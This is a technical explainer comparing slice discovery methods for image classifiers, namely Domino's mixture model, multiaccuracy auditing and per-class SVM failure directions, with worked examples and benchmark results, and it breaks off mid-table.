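$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,[\,p_j(y_i)\,\hat p_j(\hat y_i)]^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,[\,p_l(y_i)\,\hat p_l(\hat y_i)]^{\gamma}}.$$

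This $r_{ij}$ is the responsibility of component $j$ for example $i$. At $\gamma=1$ it is the probability that the example belongs to the component, given its embedding, label and prediction.

The maximisation step holds the responsibilities fixed and chooses the parameters that make the lower bound as large as possible. Let $N_j=\sum_i r_{ij}$ be the total responsibility of component $j$, which is roughly the number of examples it contains. The best parameters for the size and position of the component are weighted averages:

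$$\pi_j=\frac{N_j}{n},\qquad \mu_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}z_i,\qquad \sigma_{jm}^2=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}(z_{im}-\mu_{jm})^2,$$

where $\sigma_{jm}^2$ is the variance of coordinate $m$. For the label frequencies, let $R_{jc}$ be the component's total responsibility for examples with label $c$. The relevant part of the bound is $\gamma\sum_c R_{jc}\log p_j(c)$, and the frequencies must add up to 1. At the maximum, $\gamma R_{jc}/p_j(c)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$ for every label. Adding up over the labels gives $\lambda=\gamma N_j$, so

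$$p_j(c)=\frac{\gamma R_{jc}}{\gamma N_j}=\frac{R_{jc}}{N_j}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ cancels, so for any $\gamma > 0$ the new label frequency is the weighted share of the component's examples that have that label. The same holds for the prediction frequencies. Therefore $\gamma$ affects the result only through the expectation step, where it changes which examples each component is responsible for.

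After each expectation step the bound equals $J$, and the following maximisation step can only raise the bound, so $J$ never falls between rounds. This holds for any $\gamma$. But the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so the starting point matters. A component can also collapse onto a single example, with its variance approaching zero and its density growing without limit. scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, the documentation for the library that Domino's code extends, notes that such singularities are common with this algorithm. The code adds a small constant to every variance to guard against them.

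When $\gamma$ is not 1, $J$ is no longer an ordinary likelihood, because label probabilities raised to a power generally don't add up to 1. At $\gamma=10$, the two label terms for a component with equal numbers of old and young faces are $0.5^{10}$ each and add up to about 0.002, while those for a component with only old faces still add up to 1. The objective therefore strongly rewards label purity.

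Using a whole-number $\gamma$ is equivalent to copying each label and prediction $\gamma$ times and treating the copies as independent evidence. The resulting responsibilities can be far too confident if read as probabilities. Comparing values of $J$ is also not a valid way to choose $\gamma$, because the scale of $J$ changes with $\gamma$.

### A worked example

For example, a mixture model fitted to the data from a classifier of old and young faces might have two equally weighted components, A and B. The embedding has one coordinate, with a mean of 0 in A, a mean of 2 in B and a variance of 1 in both. Both components have the same label frequencies, but the classifier predicts "young" with probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B.

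An old face at position 0.8 is slightly closer to A. The normal density there is 0.290 for A and 0.194 for B. If the embedding alone counts ($\gamma=0$), B's responsibility is

$$\frac{0.194}{0.290+0.194}\approx 0.40.$$

Now suppose the classifier called this face young. The label frequencies cancel because they are equal, but the prediction is eight times as likely in B. At $\gamma=1$, B's responsibility becomes

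$$\frac{0.194\times0.8}{0.290\times0.1+0.194\times0.8}\approx 0.84.$$

At $\gamma=10$ the factor of 8 becomes $8^{10}$, or about a billion, and B's responsibility is almost exactly 1. The next table adds three more old faces and shows B's responsibility for each. The bottom row shows the new frequency of "young" predictions in B after one maximisation step on these four faces.

| Position | Prediction | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=10$ |
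|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Old (correct) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | Young (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | Old (correct) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1.6 | Young (wrong) | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| New frequency of "young" in B | | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The faces at 1.5 and 1.6 have nearly identical embeddings, so ordinary clustering keeps them together. At $\gamma=10$, they end up in different components because the classifier got one right and the other wrong. In this small example, the large exponent makes the clustering group faces by prediction.

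A classifier has zero accuracy on a component that contains only its mistakes, but it may do reasonably well on the wider group of similar inputs. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

### Why more dimensions need a larger exponent

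Each embedding coordinate contributes its own factor to the density, while the label and the prediction contribute only one each. As the number of coordinates grows, the embedding can therefore outweigh the error information. This is why an exponent of 10 on the label and prediction factors is reasonable with 128 coordinates but excessive with one.

Suppose A and B still have a variance of 1, but their means now differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. For an example from A, the embedding favours A by an average of $0.5^2/2=0.125$ per coordinate on the natural-log scale, which adds up to 16 over 128 coordinates. A "young" prediction favours B by $\gamma\log 8$, which is 2.1 at $\gamma=1$ and 20.8 at $\gamma=10$.

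With one coordinate, the prediction easily outweighs the embedding even at $\gamma=1$. With 128 coordinates, the prediction has almost no influence at $\gamma=1$, so an old face that typically belongs with A stays there despite the wrong prediction. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 gives the prediction and the embedding similar weight, and B's responsibility for that face is then about 0.99. The best exponent does not grow in exact proportion to the number of coordinates, because real coordinates differ in how well they separate the groups.

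### Settings and starting point

In their main experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues used 128-dimensional embeddings, 25 components and $\gamma=10$. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the discovered groups seem incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not underperform on them. They also restrict each covariance matrix to its diagonal, so each component has a separate variance for each coordinate but no correlations between coordinates. A full matrix would require 8,256 numbers per component instead of 128, which is too many to estimate reliably for a component with a few dozen examples. However, a diagonal matrix counts correlated coordinates as separate evidence, which makes the embedding seem more informative than it is.

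No single value of $\gamma$ has become standard. In their online introduction to Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 20$ with 30 components for the necktie detector and $\gamma = 40$ with 60 components for the car detector. One of the car detector's groups still had no visible theme. The released code for Domino has separate exponents for labels and predictions, both set to 1 by default. With these defaults and a 128-dimensional embedding, the errors have much less influence than they had in the published experiments.

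The starting point also needs care. Gaussian mixtures often start from k-means clusters, but when Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this, the final groups mixed different types of error. They start instead from the confusion matrix, a table that counts the examples for each combination of label and prediction. A two-class problem has four cells: true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Domino assigns each component to a cell in rotation, so 25 components give six or seven per cell. It then sets the initial responsibilities to

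$$r_{ij}=\frac{\bar Q_{ij}}{\sum_l\bar Q_{il}},\qquad \bar Q_{ij}=\begin{cases}1+\epsilon & \text{if example } i \text{ is in the cell of component } j,\\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 0.001, drawn separately for each entry. A false negative therefore starts with its responsibility split almost evenly among the false-negative components. The noise is tiny but essential. Without it, components in the same cell would start with identical parameters and receive identical updates in every round, so they would never separate.

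This scheme becomes impractical with many classes because the number of cells is the square of the number of classes. A ten-class problem has 100 cells, and the code requires at least as many components as cells to start this way. One solution is to examine each class against all the others combined, as Liu and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Liu and colleagues also used $\gamma=10$. According to them, their runs with small groups failed because the mixture model tends to form large clusters and Domino emphasizes groups with many errors. In their experiment with wrong labels, errors on negative X-rays outnumbered examples of the planted failure among positive ones, so the few relevant examples did not form a stable cluster. They then clustered only the misclassified examples within each class. Precision more than doubled for every embedding except metadata alone, though they tried this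 only once. With two classes, the misclassified examples in each class all have the same label and the same wrong prediction, so only the embedding can separate them and $\gamma$ is no longer needed.

### Ranking the components

Because the mixture model covers all the data, many of its components contain mostly correct predictions. Domino has to select the ones that represent failures. It ranks the components by the total difference between their label and prediction frequencies,

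$$s_j=\sum_c\big|\hat p_j(c)-p_j(c)\big|,$$

and returns those with the highest scores. If every face in a component is old and the classifier calls all of them young, the score is $|0-1|+|1-0|=2$, the maximum. If the classifier gets them all right, the score is 0.

However, a score of 0 does not always mean that the predictions are right. Suppose half the examples in a component are false positives and half are false negatives. Half of the labels and half of the predictions are then positive, so the frequencies match and the score is 0, even though every prediction is wrong. With two classes, correct predictions contribute equally to both frequencies and cancel, so the score is twice the difference between the false-positive and false-negative shares, as these invented components show.

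| False positives | False negatives | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.5 |

The component with a 25% error rate ranks above the one with 40%, and the component with an even mix of false positives and false negatives ranks last. Yet a single failure mode could plausibly cause both kinds of error. Blurred photographs, for example, could lead a classifier to mistake old faces for young ones and young faces for old ones.

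This problem comes from the mixture model as well as the ranking. The model treats labels and predictions as independent within a component, so if positives and negatives are equally frequent in both, each of the four combinations of label and prediction has a probability of 0.25. The model therefore assigns the same probabilities to a group of false positives and false negatives as to a group of true positives and true negatives.

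Starting from the confusion matrix reduces this risk because each component begins with almost all of its examples from one cell. False positives and false negatives start in different components, so their differences cannot cancel. A large $\gamma$ helps keep them apart. For each example, the label and prediction together contribute a factor of $0.25^{\gamma}$ in an evenly mixed component and 1 in a pure one. At $\gamma=10$, this favors the pure component by about a million to one. The embedding can still outweigh this in 128 dimensions and produce a mixed component. A simple safeguard is to calculate each component's error rate directly, weighting the examples by their responsibilities.

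The released code ranks components by the largest amount by which a class's predicted frequency exceeds its label frequency, while the published formula adds up the absolute differences for all classes. Both give the same order with two classes, but not always with more. Suppose the differences for three classes are 0.4, −0.4 and 0 in one component and 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6 in another. The published formula gives scores of 0.8 and 1.2, while the code gives 0.4 and 0.3, which reverses the order.

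The code also accepts the classifier's probabilities in place of definite predictions and averages them within each component. This keeps information about confidence, but it can make uncertainty look like error. If a classifier correctly identifies every old face in a group with 60% confidence, the published formula gives a score of 0.8. A group in which it confidently misclassifies 30% of old faces scores only about 0.6. The averaged probabilities are also not the exact solution of the maximisation step, so the guarantee that $J$ never falls no longer applies. Definite predictions avoid both problems but discard the confidence information.

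## Finding a failure direction with a linear classifier

Domino uses a classifier's errors to help form its clusters. Linear methods instead try to predict from an input's embedding alone whether the classifier is wrong. If a simple rule predicts errors well on held-out examples, the errors have something in common that the embedding captures.

### Multiaccuracy: auditing the residuals

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed an early version of this idea to find and correct errors on groups of people that nobody had labelled. Their classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the true label $y$ is 0 or 1. The residual, $f(x)-y$, is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low. The classifier is multiaccurate for a set $\mathcal C$ of test functions, each with values between −1 and 1, if

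$$\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y)\big]\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C .$$

If $c$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left-hand side is the group's average residual multiplied by its share of the data. For a group that makes up 5% of the data and whose scores are 0.4 too high on average, the product is 0.02, so the classifier would pass with a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.03. Protecting small groups therefore requires a small $\alpha$, and the number of examples an audit needs grows as $1/\alpha^2$.

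Kim and colleagues train a second model, the auditor, to predict the residual from the input, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. They run it on the whole dataset, on the examples that the original classifier classifies as positive, and on those it classifies as negative. They split the data because false positives and false negatives may have different causes. The split also helps keep opposite errors from cancelling out, as they can in Domino's ranking score.

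The algorithm selects the auditor output $h$ that correlates most strongly with the residual and uses it to correct the scores:

$$\frac{f_{t+1}(x)}{1-f_{t+1}(x)}=e^{-\eta h(x)}\,\frac{f_t(x)}{1-f_t(x)} ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a score of 1 means "woman" and the classifier gives a woman 0.3, which is odds of 0.43. If $h$ is −1 for her, meaning that scores for similar faces are too low, and $\eta$ is 1, the odds rise to 1.16 and the score to 0.54. The algorithm then audits the corrected classifier on fresh data, and repeats until the correlation is at most $\alpha$.

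Kim and colleagues tested this on a network that classified gender with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA. Their auditor used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, on embeddings from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. For faces, the auditor predicted the derivative of the loss, $1/(1-f-y)$, instead of the residual, to emphasise confident mistakes. If a woman's score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the residual goes from −0.5 to −0.9, but the derivative goes from −2 to −10.

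They audited the network with 855 faces from PPB, a collection balanced across gender and skin colour, and tested the result on 415 others. The auditor had no skin-colour labels.

| Group | Share of faces | Original error rate | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 25.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
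| Light-skinned men | 30.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

The corrections reduced errors on women but slightly increased them on men. Both effects were clearer on another collection, LFW+a, where women's error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% and men's rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove that an audited group's error rate can at most triple, apart from a small additional term, so their guarantee allows some harm to groups the classifier already handles well.

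The auditor also helps diagnose failures, because its output ranks faces by the classifier's predicted error. In the first round, the three top-ranked faces were all women, both Black and white, and the lowest-ranked were men in suits. This is unsurprising, since gender was the label and women were the harder class. After one correction, the top-ranked faces were all dark-skinned women. This result is more informative because skin colour was not part of the task, but it rests on only a few displayed images.

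An auditor trained on the classifier's own activations did somewhat worse. The error rate on PPB was 4.3% with the last layer and 5.1% with the one before it, compared with 3.9% for the autoencoder. These differences amount to about two and five of the 415 faces.

### One support vector machine per class

The coefficients of a ridge regression on an embedding already define a direction. Jain and colleagues made such a direction their main result. They treat each class separately and predict only whether the classifier is right or wrong. Their procedure has five steps.

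1. Run the classifier on the validation set and mark each example $c_i=+1$ if the prediction is correct and $c_i=-1$ if it is wrong.
2. Compute each image's CLIP embedding, then whiten and normalise it to get $\hat z_i$.
3. For each true class, train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict $c_i$ from $\hat z_i$, with equal total weight on errors and correct answers.
4. Take the vector $w$ perpendicular to the SVM's boundary as the failure direction.
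5. Rank new examples of the class by their decision value, $h(\hat z)=w\cdot\hat z+b$, with the most negative first.

With this sign convention, $w$ points towards the correct answers and $-w$ towards the failures. Every embedding has length 1, so $w\cdot\hat z$ equals $\lVert w\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\hat z$. The ranking therefore depends only on how closely an image's embedding aligns with $w$.

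Training a separate SVM for each class prevents the SVMs from just learning that some classes are harder than others. In a two-class problem, it also ensures that all the errors within a class are of one type. For example, every error in the "old" class is an old face that the classifier called young. With ten classes, a cat mistaken for a dog and a cat mistaken for a frog are both labeled −1, so the SVM has to find something they share.

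### Margin, hinge loss and C

Many boundaries may separate the errors from the correct answers about equally well. An SVM chooses one by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i a_i\,\max\big(0,\;1-c_i(w\cdot\hat z_i+b)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the balancing weight. The boundary is the set of points with a decision value of 0. The points with values of 1 and −1 form two parallel planes, each at a distance of $1/\lVert w\rVert$ from the boundary. This distance is the margin, so the first term favours a wide margin by keeping $w$ short.

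The second term is the hinge loss. An example contributes nothing if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least one margin away. Otherwise, its loss is proportional to how far it falls short of that margin. The next table shows four invented examples of old faces in two dimensions, where the first coordinate is positive for men. The first boundary has $w=(2,0)$ and $b=0.2$, and the second has $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0.1$.

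| Face | Embedding | Classifier | First decision value | First loss | Second decision value | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (0.80, 0.60) | Correct | 1.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Man | (0.28, 0.96) | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Woman | (−0.80, 0.60) | Wrong | −1.40 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Woman | (−0.80, −0.60) | Correct | −1.40 | 2.40 | −0.70 | 1.70 |

Both choices give the same boundary and ranking, but the second has twice the margin. With all balancing weights equal to 1, the total losses are 2.64 and 2.72, and the values of $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ are 2 and 0.5. At $C=1$, the objective is 4.64 for the first and 3.22 for the second, so the SVM selects the second. At $C=100$, the values are 266 and 272.5, so it selects the first. Increasing $C$ makes the SVM fit individual examples more closely, at the expense of a simpler rule that allows some exceptions.

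Both women have the same decision value even though the classifier got one of them right. The SVM is trained on whether the classifier got each image right, but it doesn't use this information to compute an image's decision value. The images with the most negative values therefore form a group that looks difficult, including some that the classifier gets right. This makes the group's accuracy informative, unlike that of a Domino component that contains only errors, which is always zero.

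The balancing weights prevent the more common outcome from dominating. In the balanced CelebA validation set, the classifier should get about 994 of the 3,590 old faces wrong and 2,596 right. A rule that called every prediction correct would be right 72% of the time without detecting any errors. The usual weights are $n/(2n_c)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $n_c$ is the number with outcome $c$. With these weights, each error counts 1.81 times and each correct answer 0.69 times, so both groups have the same total weight.

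### Measuring how consistent the errors are

An SVM always returns a direction, even when the errors have nothing in common. Jain and colleagues therefore test how well it predicts errors on data that it has not seen. They split the validation set in half, train on each half and score the result on the other. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two recalls:

$$\tfrac12\Big[P(h<0\mid c=-1)+P(h>0\mid c=+1)\Big].$$

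The first probability is the share of errors that the SVM flags, and the second is the share of correct answers that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A formula in the paper's appendix instead averages the original classifier's accuracy over the classes and does not involve the SVM. The appendix later describes the score correctly as the average of the recalls.

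Testing on held-out data is essential because the inputs have so many dimensions. In Jain and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, each SVM had about 500 validation images, or 250 in each half. With 512 coordinates, a linear boundary can almost always separate 250 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so a good fit on the training half is no evidence of a pattern. They also use the held-out score to choose $C$, and reporting the best of several scores makes the result slightly optimistic.

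On the CelebA faces, even an SVM that learned gender perfectly and flagged every old woman would score only about 0.73, because many old women are classified correctly and some old men are not. With 1,795 old men at 90.4% accuracy and 1,795 old women at 54.2%, this rule would catch about 822 of the 994 errors (83%) and leave 1,623 of the 2,596 correct answers (63%) unflagged. On the skewed validation set, with 810 women and 3,240 men, it would catch 54% of the errors and leave 87% of the correct answers unflagged, for a score of 0.71.

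The table below shows how the score changes with the gap in error rates, assuming two groups of equal size and a rule that flags exactly the harder group.

| Error rate, harder group | Error rate, easier group | Errors caught | Correct answers left alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 57% | 52% | 0.54 |
| 45.8% | 9.6% | 83% | 63% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 83% | 0.88 |

The score also depends on the size of the group. If 5% of a class has an error rate of 50% and the rest has an error rate of 10%, a rule that flags exactly that 5% catches only 21% of the errors and scores 0.59, so a rare but severe failure can have a low score. Errors that a direction predicts with a high score may still have several causes, since one direction can combine several features that each predict some of the errors.

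### Tests with planted failures

The first test was the CelebA classifier of "old" and "young" faces, whose training data linked age to gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged. Judging by the accuracies that Jain and colleagues report for each group, these two groups accounted for about 70% of the classifier's errors. Their share of the flagged images was higher, probably because a linear rule misses errors that don't fit the general pattern.

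Jain and colleagues then varied the strength of the correlation by training classifiers on versions of CelebA in which the ratio of the majority gender to the minority ranged from 1 to 8. As the ratio grew, accuracy on the minority groups fell and the SVMs' cross-validation scores rose. On handwritten digits tinted red or green, the scores also rose as the tint matched the label in more of the training images. These results support using the score to compare different degrees of one failure, but they are weaker evidence for using it to compare unrelated failures.

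A third experiment examined failures that did not involve a spurious correlation. For each of the twenty broad categories in CIFAR-100, Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images from one subcategory, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals, and trained a network to recognise the broad categories. Images from the reduced subcategory appeared more consistently at the top of the SVM's ranking than among the network's least confident predictions.

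However, they chose the subcategories on which an earlier network had performed worst. Beavers were already difficult before they removed most of the beaver images from the training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity. In a follow-up, they removed different fractions of each subcategory. The average score rose as they removed more images, and higher scores were associated with lower accuracy on the reduced subcategories.

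The score also varied between categories when the fraction was fixed at 75%. Categories with higher scores tended to have more of their errors in the reduced subcategory, so an engineer can use the scores to decide which classes to inspect first.

The method can also detect poor image quality. Jain and colleagues added pixel noise to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and to half of the validation and test images. Accuracy was 48.9% on the test set and 43.0% on its noisy images. The SVMs ranked noisy images as difficult more reliably than the network's confidence did, but the images they ranked hardest were still a mix of noisy and clean ones. Some clean photographs of a tench, a freshwater fish, were among them, perhaps because the fish was in an unusual position.

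### Failures that nobody planted

On the original ImageNet, the directions suggested that a network relied on coat colour to recognise red wolves and was sensitive to whether a person was holding a tench. To check such patterns, Jain and colleagues converted the directions into phrases and measured accuracy on the test images closest to each phrase. On average, accuracy was lower near phrases for difficult images than near phrases for easy ones.

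The directions were similar for a larger network with the same kind of architecture. The phrases from the smaller network also identified easy and difficult images for the larger one and for a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from the training data or the images themselves rather than from one particular model.

Jain and colleagues examined a potentially more serious failure in a network they trained on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. They studied the class of patients without effusion (fluid around the lung). Technicians usually take frontal X-rays from back to front, but the patient has to stand for this. If a patient is too ill to stand, they take the X-ray from front to back, which usually gives a less clear image. These front-to-back X-rays made up 38% of the class, 55% of the network's errors and 60% of the images that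 the SVM flagged.

The next table converts these shares into rates for each position.

| Position | Share of X-rays | Network's error rate | Share flagged by the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front to back | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Back to front | 62% | 9% | 18% |

Among patients without effusion, the network was twice as likely to wrongly detect it when the X-ray was taken from front to back. A plausible explanation is that the network uses the position as a sign of illness. Among patients who did have effusion, front-to-back X-rays tended to be easy for the network to classify, which fits this explanation. If the cause were instead poor image quality, the network should have been less accurate on front-to-back X-rays in both groups.

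The evidence is still inconclusive. Patients who cannot stand probably differ from the others in other ways, including which other lung conditions they have. Front-to-back X-rays were also only slightly more common among the flagged images than among the errors, so the SVM may have relied partly on something else. For lung masses, the pattern was reversed, and front-to-back X-rays ranked as difficult among patients who had masses.

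More than half of the X-rays that the SVM flagged in the "no effusion" class were false alarms, because it flagged 28% of the class and the network had misclassified only 13%. This is predictable, since the balancing weights penalize a missed error more than a false alarm when errors are rare. The ranking is therefore more useful than the cut-off at zero for deciding which images to examine.

### Comparison with Domino and other rankings

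Jain and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives on the CelebA faces. For each one, they measured how many of the top-ranked images in each class belonged to the minority gender.

The simplest alternative was the classifier's own confidence. The second was the confidence of a network stopped after 10 of its 30 passes through the training data. A network tends to learn common patterns before it memorises exceptions, so the network stopped early should be less confident about unusual faces.

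The third was Learning from Failure, which deliberately trains a biased network using the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This multiplies each example's influence on training by $p^q$ relative to the standard loss. At the default $q=0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an example with $p=0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p=0.1$. The network therefore learns mostly from examples that fit what it has already learned, and the examples it gets wrong should be those that do not fit.

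The fourth alternative was Domino, with two slices and the recommended exponent of 10 for labels and predictions. The SVMs selected the minority gender more consistently than any of the four alternatives. Judging by the phrases that described its slices, Domino also identified gender as the main failure, but it ranked the images less cleanly. The test suited the SVMs because each class had one dominant failure.

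Independent results are less favourable to the SVM method. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tested it and Domino on a classifier of blond hair that performed poorly on blond men. The SVM method had a precision-at-10 of 0.7 and Domino had 0.9. For pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto the wrong background, the scores were 0.9 and 1.0. These differences amount to about two images in each comparison, so they don't establish that Domino is better, but they show that the SVM's advantage is not general.

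*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods and Spotlight on a network meant to recognise the people in CelebA photographs. The network failed on 5.6% of all images but on 69% of those showing women in hats, often because it labelled the picture as an object. The table describes the worst group each method returned.

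| Method | Error rate in the group | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 43% | 24% |
| Domino | 62% | 64% |
| Spotlight | 92% | 33% |

The SVM's group had the lowest error rate, but its automatic description mentioned hats and left out gender, although hats caused far more errors on women than on people in general. Domino's descriptions were too general to be useful. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that a group like Domino's, with almost two thirds of all the errors, is unlikely to represent a single cause. When they looked at sample images, they found it hard to say what distinguished any of the three groups.

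### One failure per class

Each SVM produces one direction, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure in a class. They note that Domino can separate several failures more easily because it fits many clusters. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes an alternative for classifiers with several shortcuts.

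Yenamandra and colleagues tested this limitation on NICO++, a collection of photos of objects in different settings. They gave each of six classes one typical setting, such as grass for birds, and treated the five unusual settings as separate failures. The SVM method returns one list per class, and the top ten images have to cover all five failures, so its average precision-at-10 cannot exceed 0.2. It scored 0.19, which means that almost all the top-ranked images came from unusual settings, but the method did not separate one setting from another.

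Domino could return many groups but scored only 0.24 to 0.27. Yenamandra and colleagues' method, FACTS, scored 0.56 to 0.62. It first trains a second network to rely heavily on the spurious correlation, then fits a mixture model within each class. A method therefore has to represent the images in a way that separates the failures from one another, as well as be able to return several groups.

Multiaccuracy finds more failures by correcting the classifier and auditing it again. When it did this, the top-ranked faces changed from women in general to dark-skinned women. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) instead starts with many candidate directions by splitting a network's representation into separate concepts, and gives each concept a bias score. Concepts that scored above 0.55 consistently matched the known biases in two datasets.

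## What each method assumes a failure mode is

*GH-ESD* points out that most slice discovery methods define a group either as a region of embedding space or as a combination of recorded attributes. Domino and the SVM method of Jain and colleagues both look for regions, but of different shapes. Domino treats a failure mode as a compact cloud of examples whose labels and predictions differ in the same way. The SVM method treats it as a half-space within one class, the side of a flat boundary where errors are more common.

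| Assumption | Domino's mixture model | One SVM per class |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A cloud around a centre, with its own width along each coordinate | A half-space |
| Failures per class | Several, up to the number of components | One |
| Type of error | Usually the same throughout a group | Any, because the training targets are only "right" and "wrong" |
| Minimum size | None, but a cloud needs enough examples to estimate its centre and widths | None, but a small group barely moves the boundary |
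| Class label | One of the variables that define a group | Fixed before the search starts |

A linear rule can find spurious correlations only if the class is fixed in advance. Suppose a classifier predicts age from CelebA faces, and each face has two coordinates, age (1 for old, −1 for young) and gender (1 for men, −1 for women). The errors concentrate at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are old women and young men, and the correct answers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so no straight line can separate them. Within the "old" class, the errors are mostly women and the correct answers are mostly men, so a linear rule can separate them by gender alone.

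### Four constructed cases

The cases below show where the two definitions give different results. All the images belong to one class, and the classifier confuses that class with only one other. We ignore normalisation except where it changes the outcome.

A dog classifier might have two unrelated failures, dogs in snow and dogs behind fences. Ordinary pictures lie near (0, 0), snow pictures near (4, 0) and fence pictures near (0, 4). The SVM boundary with the widest margin between the failures and the ordinary pictures gives the decision value

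$$h=1-0.5x-0.5y,$$

which is 1 for ordinary pictures and −1 for both failures. The failure direction is the average of the two, so the top of the ranking mixes snow with fences. A dog behind a fence in the snow, at (4, 4), would score −3 and rank as the hardest of all, even if the validation set contained no such picture.

A mixture model can separate these failures if it has enough components to give each failure its own. If each component has a variance of 1 in both coordinates, the density at the centre of the snow pictures is about nine million times higher for the snow component than for the fence component. With too few components, the model merges the failures, as often happens in benchmarks.

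In the next case, the model fails on both very dark images, with a brightness of −3, and very bright ones, with a brightness of 3. Normal images have a brightness of 0. A linear function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so if the decision value is negative for both dark and bright images, it is negative for normal ones too. A single direction therefore can't separate both extremes from normal images, but Domino can do so with one component for each extreme.

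If the data are perfectly symmetric, the SVM finds no direction. For any nonzero $w$, $-w$ would be equally good, and because the SVM's objective is strictly convex in $w$, the midpoint $w=0$ is better than either. With real data, $w$ would point away from whichever extreme happened to have more errors.

Normalising the embeddings can sometimes let the SVM separate failures that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose every image also has a value of 1 on another coordinate, so the three kinds lie at (−3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Scaling them to length 1 moves them to about (−0.95, 0.32), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.32). A cut-off on the second coordinate now separates both extremes from the normal images. Whether a linear rule can capture a failure therefore depends on the embedding and how it is processed, as well as on the images.

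A gradual failure suits the SVM better. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 0% at a blur of 0 to 50% at a blur of 10, and the images are spread evenly over this range. If blur corresponds to a direction in the embedding, ranking the images along it also ranks them by their risk of error.

The blurred images have no natural boundary between them, so a mixture model has to divide the range of blur into arbitrary pieces. Whether an image belongs to an error slice can depend on the number of pieces. The table shows what happens to an image with a blur of 7 if the model divides the range evenly.

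| Number of pieces | Piece that contains the image | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 5 to 7.5 | 31% | 23% | 8 points |
| Five | 6 to 8 | 35% | 22.5% | 12.5 points |

With the ten-point margin Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments, the image is in an error slice only in the second row. Splitting a failure across several groups is not always a serious problem. Plumb and colleagues count a failure as found if several returned groups together cover enough of it, but a person still has to notice that those groups belong together.

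In the last case, the classifier gets a random 20% of images wrong. The SVM still returns a direction, but its held-out score stays near 0.5, so the user can tell that the errors have no linear pattern. Domino has no equivalent check. With a large exponent, it can still group the errors into components with 100% error rates, even though the images in them have nothing in common except being misclassified. Assigning new images to the components by their embeddings alone would reveal this, because every component would then have an error rate of about 20%.

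Finding no pattern doesn't show that a model is sound. This classifier still gets one image in five wrong. In practice, the errors might follow a pattern that the embedding omits, or one too rare to detect in the available data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give practitioners a "false sense of security", and advise them to keep running standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test data.

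### How well real failures fit the assumptions

Domino assumes that label and prediction are independent within a component. This assumption fails for any group with mixed labels on which the classifier works even moderately well.

For example, suppose a set of 100 dark photographs has 50 of old faces and 50 of young ones, and the classifier is 70% accurate on each age. Each class then has 35 correct predictions and 15 errors. A single mixture component would instead imply 25 photographs for each combination of label and prediction.

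The assumption does hold when every member of a group has the same label, because splitting the photographs then improves the model's objective. The next table shows the average contribution per photograph to Domino's objective $J$, where higher is better. It leaves out the embedding, which we assume fits equally well in every case.

| Components | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|
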